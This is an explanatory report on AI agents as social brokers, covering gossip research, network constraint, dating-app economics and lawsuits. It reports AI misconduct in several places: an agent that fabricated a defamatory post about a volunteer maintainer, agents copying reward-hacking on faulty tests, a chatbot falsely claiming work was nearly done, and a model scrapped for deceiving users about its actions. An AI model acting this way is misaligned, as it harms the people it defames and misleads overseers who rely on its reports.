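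In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) let people contribute money to a group fund, then move to a new group. Before moving, they could send a note about a group member to that person's next group, and in some versions of the game the new group could exclude that person. Participants readily sent these notes, and groups used them to exclude selfish players. The others could then contribute with less fear of being exploited. People who had been excluded later contributed about as much as everyone else, so exclusion seems to have made them more cooperative, at least while the threat remained.

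Talk can also make people trust each other less. Ronald Burt and Marc Knez (1995) studied managers at a large technology company and found that third parties amplified distrust as well as trust. When two managers had contacts in common, they trusted each other more if their relationship was strong, but were more likely to distrust each other if it was weak. Burt and Knez attribute this to people's tendency to tell stories that match what the listener already seems to think. A friend who can see that Tom is annoyed with Ines is more likely to tell him about a time she was late than a time she was generous.

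These experiments provide little evidence about lying. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* points out that in many gossip experiments, participants only face the threat of gossip and nobody gossips. In its own model, cooperation breaks down once players can lie strategically about reputations. Something must therefore keep gossip fairly honest in ordinary life. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers two possibilities, that listeners check stories against each other and that tellers have social bonds to protect. Fear may also help. According to *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, gossip is an easy way to punish a cheat but puts the gossiper at risk if the target finds out who was talking.

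### What may change when an agent tells the story

When Tom complains about Ines in the pub, perhaps five people hear him. They know whether he tends to exaggerate, and one of them may know Ines and defend her. If the story turns out to be false, they will take his next one less seriously. Ines will probably hear about it and can give her side.

Tom's agent might instead send its report to hundreds of landlords' agents, in messages that no person reads. It has no friendships to protect, so it loses nothing by sending a false report, although Tom or the operator may face consequences if someone traces the report to them. The agents that receive it may have no other information about Ines, and so no basis for questioning it. Ines's applications go unanswered, and she may never learn that there is a report she could deny.

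The agent can also attach the bank record showing that the rent never arrived, which is better evidence than Tom's memory. But it may not know that Ines apologised in the kitchen and agreed to pay in instalments. If agents handled the whole tenancy, a complaint about how Ines negotiated may really be about her software.

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* argues that to promote cooperation, gossip has to come from a wish to help others. An agent has whatever aim its user or operator gives it. A well-designed agent would not spread rumours out of jealousy, which could be an advantage, but an agent told to get Tom the best tenant might disparage other landlords.

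### "Feral" gossip and the case of Kevin Roose

*AI Gossip* (2025), by the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, makes the fullest argument that AI gossip is dangerous. They define gossip as one party telling another something "juicy" about an absent person. Juicy information must not be common knowledge, and it typically concerns a breach of some norm. They argue that chatbots produce gossip in this sense without being conscious or having any of the feelings that usually prompt it.

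Krueger and Osler are most worried about gossip that bots pass to other bots, which they call "feral". People welcome juicy stories from each other only if the stories are plausible. Someone who tells an absurd story about a colleague makes listeners doubt what else they have said, so people have a reason not to exaggerate. Krueger and Osler argue that bots have no such reason. A story could grow more extreme as it passes between bots, and the person it concerns would not know.

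Their main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*. In 2023 he published a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in which it called itself Sydney, professed love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The story spread widely and Microsoft restricted the chatbot. Over the following months, friends and readers sent Roose screenshots of other companies' chatbots being hostile to him. Google's Gemini accused him of sensationalism. Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs about his faults and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

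AI researchers thought the likely cause was that articles about Sydney had entered the training data of later models. Krueger and Osler go further and suggest that the accusations came from the bots, since no people had accused Roose of manipulating Sydney. It is hard to establish that nobody had, because so many people commented on the story online. If some of them criticised Roose, the chatbots were repeating human gossip. The harm to him would be much the same, but the case would be weaker evidence that stories grow wilder as bots exchange them.

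Roose was also unusually well placed to respond. People who asked chatbots about him told him the answers, and he could write about it in a national newspaper. A lodger whom a screening agent describes as unreliable has neither advantage.

People may also start such rumours deliberately. In the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, Krueger and Osler predict that users will feed gossip to bots because they know the bots will spread it. The user would then benefit from a smear without having to tell it to anyone who might object.

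### An agent's attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, the same software that made Jack Luo's dating profile. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's change to matplotlib's code because the project requires a human who understands each contribution.

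In his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh describes what happened next. The agent looked up his past contributions and personal information, then published a post accusing him of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity. It made up some details and left out that the maintainers had set this task aside for new programmers to practice on.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" and claimed he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. His instructions told the agent to have strong opinions and not to back down. When it reported that people were unhappy, he says he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the attack, and had been switching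 between AI companies so that none could see everything it did.

Nobody who knew Shambaugh could therefore hold the teller to account. The owner apologised but is anonymous, so has no public reputation to lose. In his first post, Shambaugh asked what would happen if an employer's AI system found the attack while reviewing a job application. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a person who read the attack could at least ask him about it.

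The attack persuaded some readers. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the original discussion. This is his own impression of comments about himself, but it suggests that the chance to reply matters a great deal, since most of the support came from people who had seen only the agent's version.

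The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh noticed, and the site took the article down and admitted the mistake. The site had a reputation to protect, and both Shambaugh and its readers knew whom to complain to, whereas the agent's owner faced neither constraint.

### What agents say about each other on Moltbook

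One person's bad experience cannot show how agents usually talk about others. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) compared gossip on Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, with gossip on PTT, a large Taiwanese forum used by people. They took 1,500 random posts from each and counted those that praised or criticised a particular person or agent who was not part of the conversation.

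Gossip was much rarer among the agents. When the researchers left out gossip about human celebrities and politicians, it made up 13.8% of human posts on PTT and 2.3% of agent posts on Moltbook, a sixfold difference. More than half of the Moltbook sample consisted of automated posts about digital tokens. Without those, the agents' figure rose to 5.3%, and the human figure was still 2.6 times as high.

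The researchers then examined how others replied.

| | PTT (people) | Moltbook (agents) |
|---|---|---|
| First reply disputed the judgement | 26.0% | 6.6% |
| Any reply disputed it | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| Nobody disputed it after an early reply had agreed | 44.7% | 83.6% |

On both sites, the first reply usually agreed, but people often reopened the question later and agents seldom did. Moltbook's threads were shorter, which left less room for argument, but the gap remained when Hua and colleagues compared the same number of replies on each site.

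This supports Krueger and Osler's fear that false stories would go uncorrected, but gives less support to their prediction that bots embellish freely. Agents backed up their judgements of other agents with a quotation, log or other document 37% of the time, compared with 9% for people discussing partners, friends and colleagues. On both sites, fewer than about one in a hundred judgements rested on hearsay alone. Agents may have disagreed less because there was less to dispute, but the study can't settle this because it did not check whether the judgements were true.

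There are other reasons for caution. Only 37 of the 1,500 Moltbook posts contained gossip, and the figures on disputes come from 61 agent threads, including some found through keyword searches. The PTT posts were in Mandarin and covered 20 years, while the Moltbook posts were in English and covered the site's first seven weeks. Almost all the human gossip about peers came from a relationships board, where people can describe what they saw a partner do but rarely have documents to show.

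AI models also did the coding, and may miss the same things as the agents that wrote the posts. Two people checked a sample and found that the AI coder had discarded some relevant Moltbook replies as off-topic. After correcting for the coder's errors, Hua and colleagues still found that the share of threads with disputes was 1.5 to 3.6 times as high among humans as on Moltbook. The finding that disputes are more common in human threads therefore seems fairly secure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

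### What users tell their agents

Most of the agents' gossip was about other agents, but 22% of it, or about eight posts in the sample, was about their own users. If the sample is representative, agents published several thousand such posts in Moltbook's first seven weeks. Some may have been compliments, and Hua and colleagues do not report how many revealed anything private.

A personal agent needs private information to be useful. To bargain over the rent, Ines's agent has to know the most she can pay, and telling Tom's agent would cost her money. To find her a suitable home, it may need to know about an illness or a recent divorce. People can confide in friends partly because a friend who repeated such things would risk losing the friendship. An agent loses nothing by repeating them, and Ines may not find out that it did.

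Users can forbid their agents to reveal secrets. The instructions for the agent MJ Rathbun did so bluntly, then called everything else "fair game". But a ban works only if the agent can recognise what its user would want to keep private, which often depends on who is asking. Someone might be happy for a flatmate to know about their divorce, but not a landlord.

Breaches of confidence could also discourage honest gossip. If Ines thinks her agent repeats what she tells it in confidence, she may stop telling it about bad landlords, and other tenants will miss the warning.

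### Games in which gossip made agents cooperate

Defenders of agents can point to experiments in which gossip made agents treat each other much better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which a donor could give something up so that a recipient gained more than the donor lost. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay a donor. The researchers told each agent to pursue its own long-term gain. In some games, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. They call this system ALIGN.

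| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, and with gossip, the last three models' results varied a lot between runs. But every model cooperated more when gossip was possible, and six of the eight did not cooperate at all without it.

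The agents also coped with some lying. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never helped anyone and that praised each other while falsely criticising everyone else. Most models still earned more than the liars, because they compared the public messages with their own experience and trusted the liars less. But a landlord who has never met Ines has no experience of her to compare with the gossip.

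When the researchers replaced the written messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed in advance what the numbers meant. Some models did worse even with that agreement. This suggests that written messages help agents decide what counts as bad behaviour, as well as who is guilty of it.

Gossip helped much less when the agents knew when the game would end. Most of the reasoning models then refused to help, since a good reputation is useless after the last round. Zhu and colleagues show mathematically that cooperation can last if the agents' discount factor, the weight they give to the next round relative to this one, is at least *c*/*b*. This resembles Nowak and Sigmund's condition, but it is about how much agents care about the future rather than how many reputations they know.

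An earlier system, RepuNet, produced equally large gains, but gossip contributed little to them. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) used RepuNet to let 20 agents record opinions of each other, gossip, and choose whom to deal with. The agents played three games, and the researchers switched off parts of the system to see which mattered.

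| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no recorded reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The percentages show how often agents cooperated near the end. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 points as long as agents could still form opinions from their own dealings. There were only 20 agents, so they probably met often enough to learn about each other directly. Zhu and colleagues' agents never met the same partner twice, so they had to rely on what others told them. Gossip should matter most in that situation, which is also when people use a broker.

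About 90% of the gossip in RepuNet's energy-saving game was positive, and praise carries little information if nearly everyone gets it. A landlord's agent that hears only good things about every applicant can't tell which of them left a previous home owing rent. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that chat models mostly posted neutral comments when a donor refused to help, though reasoning models criticised the donor. How well agents enforce norms may therefore depend on whether their developers have trained them to be agreeable.

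In both experiments, agents judged other agents by moves they could observe exactly. Neither experiment tested whether agents can judge people fairly, or whether people behave better when they know agents are talking about them.

### When bad behaviour is copied

Reporting misconduct can lead to more of it if listeners imitate what they hear about. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. They could act honestly, by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed the faulty test, or dishonestly, by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

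Agents could see what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

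The agents in these experiments saw the cheating code itself, so they learned both that someone had cheated and how to do it. Gossip usually gives less detail. A warning that Ines left without paying does not teach other tenants much about how to cheat, but a detailed account of how she got around a deposit rule might.

Explicit disapproval worked better than rejection. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. That fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. Agents seem to have relied more on the official record than on a teammate's complaint to judge what was allowed. If that holds outside programming, an operator that keeps promoting a dishonest landlord could undo the effect of tenants' warnings.

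Hua and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook rarely object to each other's judgements. Vaid's results suggest that when an agent does object to misconduct, others often listen. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's cheat had been accepted and Claude had seen it.

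## The case that the broker gains power and its users grow dependent

If Tom, Ines and most of their friends use the same AI broker, its operator can influence whom each of them meets and what they hear about one another. Critics worry that this would give one company power over many relationships. They also worry that users would gradually lose the contacts or social skills they would need to manage without the broker.

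### How a shared broker ties people down

Ronald Burt's constraint index, a standard measure in network research, rises when a person has few contacts or when those contacts have ties to one another. The documentation of igraph, a program for analysing networks, gives this formula for person *i*:

*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ + Σₖ *p*ᵢₖ*p*ₖⱼ)²

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of person *i*'s ties that go to contact *j*, and *k* stands for each of the other contacts. The second term in the brackets adds indirect routes to *j* through people who also know *j*. Squaring the total gives extra weight to contacts who account for a large part of someone's network.

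Suppose Ines has three friends who do not know each other, and all ties count equally. Each friend has a third of her ties, so her score is 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. Then all four start using one AI broker with 1,000 clients. Ines now has four ties, each with a quarter of the total. If her friends have no ties except to her and the broker, half of each friend's ties go to the broker. The broker accounts for a quarter of Ines's network directly and another three eighths through her friends (3 × 1/4 × 1/2). The sum is five eighths, or 0.39 when squared. The three friends add about 0.06 each, which raises her score to 0.58.

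| Ines's contacts | Her score |
|---|---|
| Three friends who do not know each other | 0.33 |
| Four friends who do not know each other | 0.25 |
| Three friends and a broker they all use, if the friends have no other ties | 0.58 |
| The same, if each friend also has two ties outside the group | 0.38 |

The shared broker makes Ines more constrained, whereas a fourth friend would have made her less so. But the last row shows that the increase is small if her friends have more relationships of their own.

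The broker's score is only about 0.003, even if all its clients come in groups like this one. If Ines leaves, she loses a quarter of her ties while the broker loses a thousandth of its own, so she has much more reason to accept its terms than it does to accept hers.

Researchers have linked low constraint to higher pay, faster promotion and better ideas, but Burt may have misinterpreted these findings. Johnson and Sasson (2026), in *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, simulated more than 80,000 networks and repeated two earlier studies. They found that differences in constraint come overwhelmingly from how many contacts people have and how evenly they divide their time among them. Ties between contacts, which are central to Burt's theory, made little difference. People with low constraint may therefore do well simply because they know more people.

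Ines's case is unusual because 0.33 of her index score of 0.58 comes from the ties between her friends and the broker. The index therefore reflects the broker's position here, but the earlier findings are weak evidence of how much that position would harm her.

### What the index leaves out

The formula treats the AI broker as one more contact, but its operator is the one that stands to gain. Suppose Ines has three friends and uses Tinder, Hinge and Match.com, with no ties among the six. If each app counts as a separate contact, her score is 0.17. But Match Group owns all three apps, and if they count as one contact with half of her ties, her score doubles to 0.33.

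The index also doesn't measure conduct. Maya would get the same score whether she invited Tom and Ines to supper or kept them apart and lied to both. *Brokering or Sitting Between Two Chairs?*, an article on workplace gossip, describes why a broker might be tempted to deceive both sides. When people in different groups seldom talk to each other, a broker can slant what each group hears with little risk that anyone will compare the two versions. The risk would also be low for an AI broker with a thousand clients, since most of them will never meet.

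Burt's original formula also multiplied each contact's term by a measure of how hard that contact would be to replace. According to Johnson and Sasson, almost all later researchers have set this measure to 1 for everyone. Suppose it is 1 for Ines's friends but only 0.2 for the broker, because she could easily switch to another. Her score then falls from 0.58 to 0.27, which is lower than before she used a broker. Much of the argument about power therefore depends on how easily users could leave.

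### Why people distrust brokers, and what keeps brokers in place

A broker's position has never been secure. Each side may suspect the broker of favouring the other side or its own interests, because neither side can see everything the broker does. Once the two sides know each other, they can also deal directly. *Stabilizing brokerage* (Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom, 2011) calls brokerage fragile for reasons like these and identifies three mechanisms that can stabilise it: social isolation, capture and "organizational grafting".

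An isolated broker has no ties to either group, so it has no cousin or old friend to favour. AI software fits this description better than any human matchmaker. Its operator does not, because the operator may have investors, advertisers and business partners, some of whom may be landlords. Isolation also removes a check on the broker, since an outsider does not have to face the neighbours after a bad match.

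A captured broker serves one side. This can reduce suspicion, because everyone knows which side that is. Tom would expect Ines's personal agent to bargain for her, just as he would expect her lawyer to, and he could use an agent of his own. If one company runs both agents, it is harder to know whose interests each one serves. Suppose Ines would pay up to $900 a month and Tom would accept as little as $700. Both would accept any rent in between, and the operator may know both limits, which neither of them would tell the other. If landlords pay the operator a commission and lodgers use the service free, the operator has a reason to settle near $900. Ines could not tell that a lower rent had been possible.

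Organisational grafting attaches the broker's work to an organisation that can stand behind it. Golub and colleagues suggest that this may be the most stable and effective of the three approaches, but also the most demanding of institutions. Many pre-modern merchant towns did something similar by licensing a few brokers for each product to pair foreign merchants with local buyers. The towns set the brokers' fees in advance, restricted what information they could disclose and barred them from trading for themselves.

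A city or university could license an AI broker for lodgings on similar terms. Most of today's operators set their own rules and profit from the result. Germany Talks, a project run by newspapers that pairs people who disagree about politics, is closer to the older model because its organisers do not stay in the conversation or charge for a second one.

Some evidence also suggests that people trust go-betweens more than they trust other colleagues. *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a systematic review, describes Luo's study of Chinese and Taiwanese technology firms. Employees who linked colleagues in advice networks seemed more trustworthy to others than those who did not. The review points out that brokers have a reason to behave well, because one caught cheating would lose the benefits of the position. But colleagues can watch a go-between at work for years,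 whereas an app's users see only their own dealings with it. Luo also expected trusted go-betweens to increase general trust within the company, but the data did not support this.

### When a good match loses a customer

A broker may lose business by doing its job well. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone wants to ditch the middleman* gives the example of a homeowner who finds a good handyman through a platform and hires him directly from then on. Robert Bray, a professor at Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management, calls this "the worst possible thing" for a platform, because customers teach one another to leave.

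Dating companies have an even more obvious problem, since happy couples usually stop paying. Critics infer that these companies profit from keeping people single. Whether they do depends on how users react to poor matches.

Suppose a dating app costs $20 a month. Each month, 10% of its users leave with a partner and another 5% give up, so the average user stays 6.7 months and pays about $133. The company then makes its matches worse, and only 5% a month find a partner. If 7% now give up each month, the average stay rises to 8.3 months and the company earns about $167 from each user. But if 15% give up, the average stay falls to five months and the company earns only $100. A dating company can therefore gain from mediocre matching only if its users don't notice, or if they think other apps are no better.

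Users may well not notice, because someone who has had six dull dates can't see the people the software never suggested, and may blame bad luck or themselves. But companies need couples who recommend them to single friends, and Hinge advertises itself as an app "designed to be deleted".

Charging per date, as Known and Amata do, makes the conflict more direct. Amata charges $20 a date, so it earns $20 from a user who meets the right person on the first date and $200 from one who needs ten. Charging couples only if they were still together after six months would reward good matches instead, but the company would need a way to find out who had stayed together.

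Operators of personal agents are less likely to lose customers this way. Tom and Ines have little use for a matchmaker after they meet, but each might go on using an agent to arrange repairs, split bills and remember birthdays. Their friendship gives these agents more to do, so the operators don't need to keep the two apart to stay involved.

### The cases against Match Group

Several lawsuits have accused Match Group of exploiting its users, and the clearest outcomes concern how it charged them. The company agreed to a $14 million judgment to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case over Match.com's six-month guarantee and its handling of cancellations and disputed payments, according to Levine (2026) in *Match Group $14M FTC Settlement (Match.com)*. The guarantee promised another six months free to users who did not meet someone special, and the commission objected that Match had not made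 the conditions clear enough. By late November 2026 there was still no claim form for refunds.

Match Group's Tinder also charged older people more. Levine (2026), in *Tinder $60.5M Age Discrimination Class Action Settlement*, reports a $60.5 million settlement for about 268,000 Californians who paid for premium versions of the app when they were over 29, or over 28 for later purchases. That is about $226 each before legal costs. Tinder needed only a customer's age to do this. An AI matchmaker that has interviewed someone about past relationships could guess much better how much they would pay for a date.

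Two other cases concern whom the company accepts as users. EconoTimes' *Hinge Faces Proposed $1.7 Billion Suit Over Alleged Unexplained Male-User Bans* describes a complaint that a man identified as G.I. filed in New York on 21 November 2026. He says he was paying about $500 a month when Hinge banned him without explanation, kept his money and rejected his appeal. He is also seeking to represent other users. Law360's *Match Group Hit With Del. Suit Over Dating App Safety* covers a Delaware case in which a stockholder wants to see board records to investigate whether directors properly monitored reports of sexual assault and other violence involving users.

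The New York plaintiff thinks the company bans people too readily, while the Delaware stockholder suspects that it takes too little care over dangerous ones. Neither complaint establishes what happened, but both may be right, since a company can ban harmless people and miss dangerous ones. The power to ban protects users from violent dates, but it can also cut an innocent person off from a large share of the single people in a city.

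None of these cases shows that Match Group hides good matches to keep people subscribed, though a proposed class action in New York comes a little closer. According to Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says*, a user alleges that Match.com advertises people's "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that they cost extra. If so, the company sells access to the matches it considers best, which gives it a reason to make the ordinary ones less attractive. Other users sued in 2024 over design features they called addictive. To prove that an app holds back good matches, users would probably need the company's records of which people it could have suggested and chose not to.

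### How an operator could steer its users

When two people deal with each other through an AI agent, the agent's developer also has a part in the relationship. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the developer as a third party whose goals may not match the user's. It also points out that an assistant acts for its user but can influence them too, by affecting what information and opportunities reach them. All four authors have positions at Google, so people within the industry share this concern with its opponents.

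An operator could use this influence to change what its users think, or to change whom they meet without changing their opinions.

An operator that wanted to change opinions could have its agent argue openly or slip a slanted remark into its answers whenever the subject came up. Users who hear an open argument can look for the other side. They have less reason to do so if they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them.

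Everything Ines knows about Tom may come from her agent, so a slanted summary could put her off him before they meet. But she might still meet him and make up her own mind.

Selection does not require persuasion. If an operator leaves Tom's room off Ines's list, it doesn't need to influence her opinion of him, because she never hears of him. She also can't correct the omission by meeting him, as she could correct a slanted summary.

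Outsiders could test for this kind of favouritism by asking an agent 200 times to choose between two equally good rooms. Only one landlord would pay the operator a commission at a time, and the test would switch which one. An impartial agent should choose the paying landlord about 100 times. If it did so 120 times, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But outsiders often don't know who pays the operator, so the operator would need to disclose its commissions first.

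An agent can also fail its user when its operator has nothing to gain. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a brief for comments, and the assistant sends it outside the firm. A personal agent could similarly tell a friend's whole circle about a surprise party, or a landlord about an illness. Asking the user more questions would prevent some of these mistakes, but an agent that asks about everything saves little time. A worse possibility is that the user can't find out that anything went wrong. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it deceived users about its actions.

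### Telling dependence from convenience

People who use an agent every day do not necessarily depend on it. If Ines's agent stopped working and she had to spend an hour a week arranging her own social life, she would lose only a convenience. She would be dependent if she could no longer arrange it well, or no longer did so at all. She might also be stuck for a reason unrelated to her abilities, such as having no way to reach people except through the broker.

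Most of the available evidence is about how people feel. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews, and observation at home and at work. Several of the researchers work at Google. Participants most commonly felt more able to shape their own lives, including, for some, their relationships.

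Charmaine in Singapore (all names are pseudonyms) said that using AI had improved how she communicated at work. Her colleagues told her she spoke differently, and she thought male colleagues took her more seriously. If she now speaks better even without AI, she has gained a skill rather than lost one. Valerie, also in Singapore, said AI saved her enough time to take two-hour lunches with her colleagues. But she also worried about becoming too reliant on it, and an American named Travis had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

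The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains and used AI for more sensitive matters. Angela, an American who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, called her chatbot her "personal trainer", "nutritionist" and "advisor". She had few people to turn to before she relied on it, so her isolation may have led to her heavy use rather than the other way round, and she would also find it hardest to stop.

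These users kept using chatbots that made mistakes. Rhonda, who owns a small business, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She went on using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. She may have sensibly judged that this help outweighed the failure, but it also means an operator may be able to let people down quite badly without losing them.

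Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked about social life more directly in *Futuring Social Assemblages*. Their 24 participants were online graduate students in computer science who wanted to expand their social connections. Twelve of them discussed how AI might help, and the researchers turned the ideas into fifteen illustrated stories about future products. They then interviewed 18 participants about the stories, including six of those twelve. Participants feared that AI would make people more isolated and their relationships less authentic, and that users might lose some of their identity and ability to act socially. They also worried that friends and colleagues would receive AI-written messages without their consent.

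Those fears came from a small group with unusual technical knowledge and concerned products that mostly did not exist. Neither this study nor Beacock and colleagues' measured whether anyone had become worse at making friends or less likely to contact them. An experiment could do so by giving half its participants an agent for personal messages, taking it away after three months, and counting how many friends everyone contacted in the following month. If the former users contacted fewer friends than the other participants, they had probably become dependent. If they contacted just as many and only missed the help, the agent had been a convenience. Gabriel and colleagues have called for long randomised trials of this general kind.

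Users can also depend on an operator's decisions, even if they keep their own skills. In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, changed its language model and added safeguards against erotic role play. Gabriel and colleagues report that many users were devastated, and that one compared the change to a partner being "lobotomized". Replika is a companion rather than a broker, so its users lost something they had talked to directly. An update to an AI twin could change how its owner came across to other people, who might not know that anything had changed.

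### How far rival brokers would help

Defenders of AI brokers reply that users who dislike one can go to another. There are already many dating apps and several AI matchmakers, and people can write messages with whichever chatbot they like. But changing brokers is easy only if the new one has enough users. If nearly every landlord in the city uses one service, a fairer rival that lists only ten rooms is not much use to Ines.

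Competition also doesn't always lower prices. Hatfield's *Collusion in Brokered Markets* examines American estate agents, who typically charged 6% of a home's price, with half going to the buyer's agent, even though many agents competed for customers. In Hatfield's model, agents need each other to complete sales and can refuse to work with anyone who charges less, so fees can stay high however many agents there are. The same could happen with AI brokers if Tom used one company's agent and Ines another's, because established operators could refuse to let their agents deal with a cheaper newcomer's.

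Rivals may also weaken the guarantees that make a broker useful. In a model by Fainmesser (2014), an intermediary's exclusive position lets it keep dealings honest. Suppose Ines could gain $1,000 by leaving without paying her rent, but a ban from the only broker in town would cost her $3,000, so she would pay. If there were a rival broker with a 75% chance of accepting her, the ban would cost her only $750 on average, and she would gain by cheating. Brokers could prevent this by sharing lists of people they had banned, but someone banned by mistake would then be unable to use any of them.

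### Agents and contacts that users could keep

A user might avoid some of these problems by owning the agent. People with some technical confidence can already do this with OpenClaw, the free program that made Jack Luo's dating profile. The model it runs on usually belongs to a company, but users can change models and keep the rest of their setup.

Owning an agent does not give the user control over the places it visits. Luo had his own agent, but other people ran and set the rules for the dating sites where such agents met. Independence from any single AI company also removes a check on the user. The man behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh switched between AI companies so that none could see everything the agent was doing. That protected his privacy but also made it harder for the companies to notice the abuse.

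Portable contacts would help people leave a broker without losing touch with those they met through it. The simplest version is an exchange of phone numbers. Once two people who meet for dinner through Known have done this, the company can't control whether they meet again. The risk of losing touch is greater when all contact runs through the broker's own messaging system, or when only the agents have each other's details.

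Since 2018, Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has let people obtain personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and take it to another. Ines could use it to move her profile and interview answers. It probably wouldn't cover a compatibility score the company worked out itself, and she can't use it in a way that harms other people's rights, which complicates any transfer of their messages or personal details. A good reputation is even harder to move, because a new broker has to decide whether to believe ratings a competitor collected. Gabriel and colleagues want developers to guarantee data portability, along with shared technical standards that would let agents from different companies work together.

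### A duty of loyalty

Critics sometimes propose a legal duty for operators to put their users first. Human agents often have this duty already. For example, a lawyer negotiating for Ines may not secretly take a commission from Tom. Software cannot owe anyone a legal duty, so the duty would have to fall on the company that runs it.

Existing law gives users some protection. Gabriel and colleagues describe a case in which an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and a tribunal ruled in February 2024 that the airline had to honour it. The ruling held the airline responsible for what its chatbot promised but did not require the chatbot to look for the customer's best deal. The Data Care Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would have gone further by imposing duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online companies that hold personal data,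 but Congress did not pass it.

Gabriel and colleagues ask developers to acknowledge a duty of care towards users who invest emotionally or financially in an AI companion. But an operator can show care without being loyal to its users. For example, it could give plenty of notice before closing a service, yet have spent years recommending the landlords who paid it most.

A duty of loyalty suits a personal agent better than a matchmaker. Ines's agent works for her, so it is at least clear whom it should put first, although the law would have to stop it from lying to Tom on her behalf. A matchmaker works for both of them and can't put both first when they want different things. The rules of the old merchant towns seem more useful for matchmakers: a fixed fee, no dealing on the broker's own account, and limits on what the broker may tell one side about the other.

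## Can an AI tell who will get on?

People have good reason to rely on an AI broker if it can tell who will get on, but otherwise they are trusting the operator's compatibility scores when those scores don't predict compatibility. The optimists' case depends on the broker having this ability, because an introduction does little for trust if the two people don't like each other. Part of the case against brokers depends on it too, because users who stop practising how to judge people get little in return if the scores are meaningless.

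Most of the research measures whether two people like each other or want to meet again, not whether they trust each other. Someone can like a flatmate and still move out owing them rent. But people seldom come to trust someone they don't want to see again.

### Attraction that is specific to a pair

Dating companies were selling matches based on compatibility long before AI twins. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested whether questionnaires could predict compatibility. Before 15 speed-dating events, 350 undergraduates each spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values and ideal partner. Each student had about twelve four-minute dates and rated their desire for each person on a nine-point scale.

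The researchers split each rating into parts. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5. Ines is generous and gives her dates 6 on average, one point more than usual. Leo is popular and gets 7 on average, two points more than usual. We would therefore expect Ines to rate Leo 8. If she gives him 9, the extra point is specific to the pair, because neither her generosity nor his popularity explains it.

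Matchmakers charge mainly for that extra point, because a service that could only identify popular people would recommend Leo to everyone, and he can't date everyone.

The questionnaires predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in how much students desired others in general, and 7% to 27% of the variation in how much others desired them. They predicted essentially none of the variation specific to a particular pair, even though Joel and colleagues used a machine-learning method that can detect complicated combinations of answers. Nearly all of their models of this variation did worse than guessing the average for every pair.

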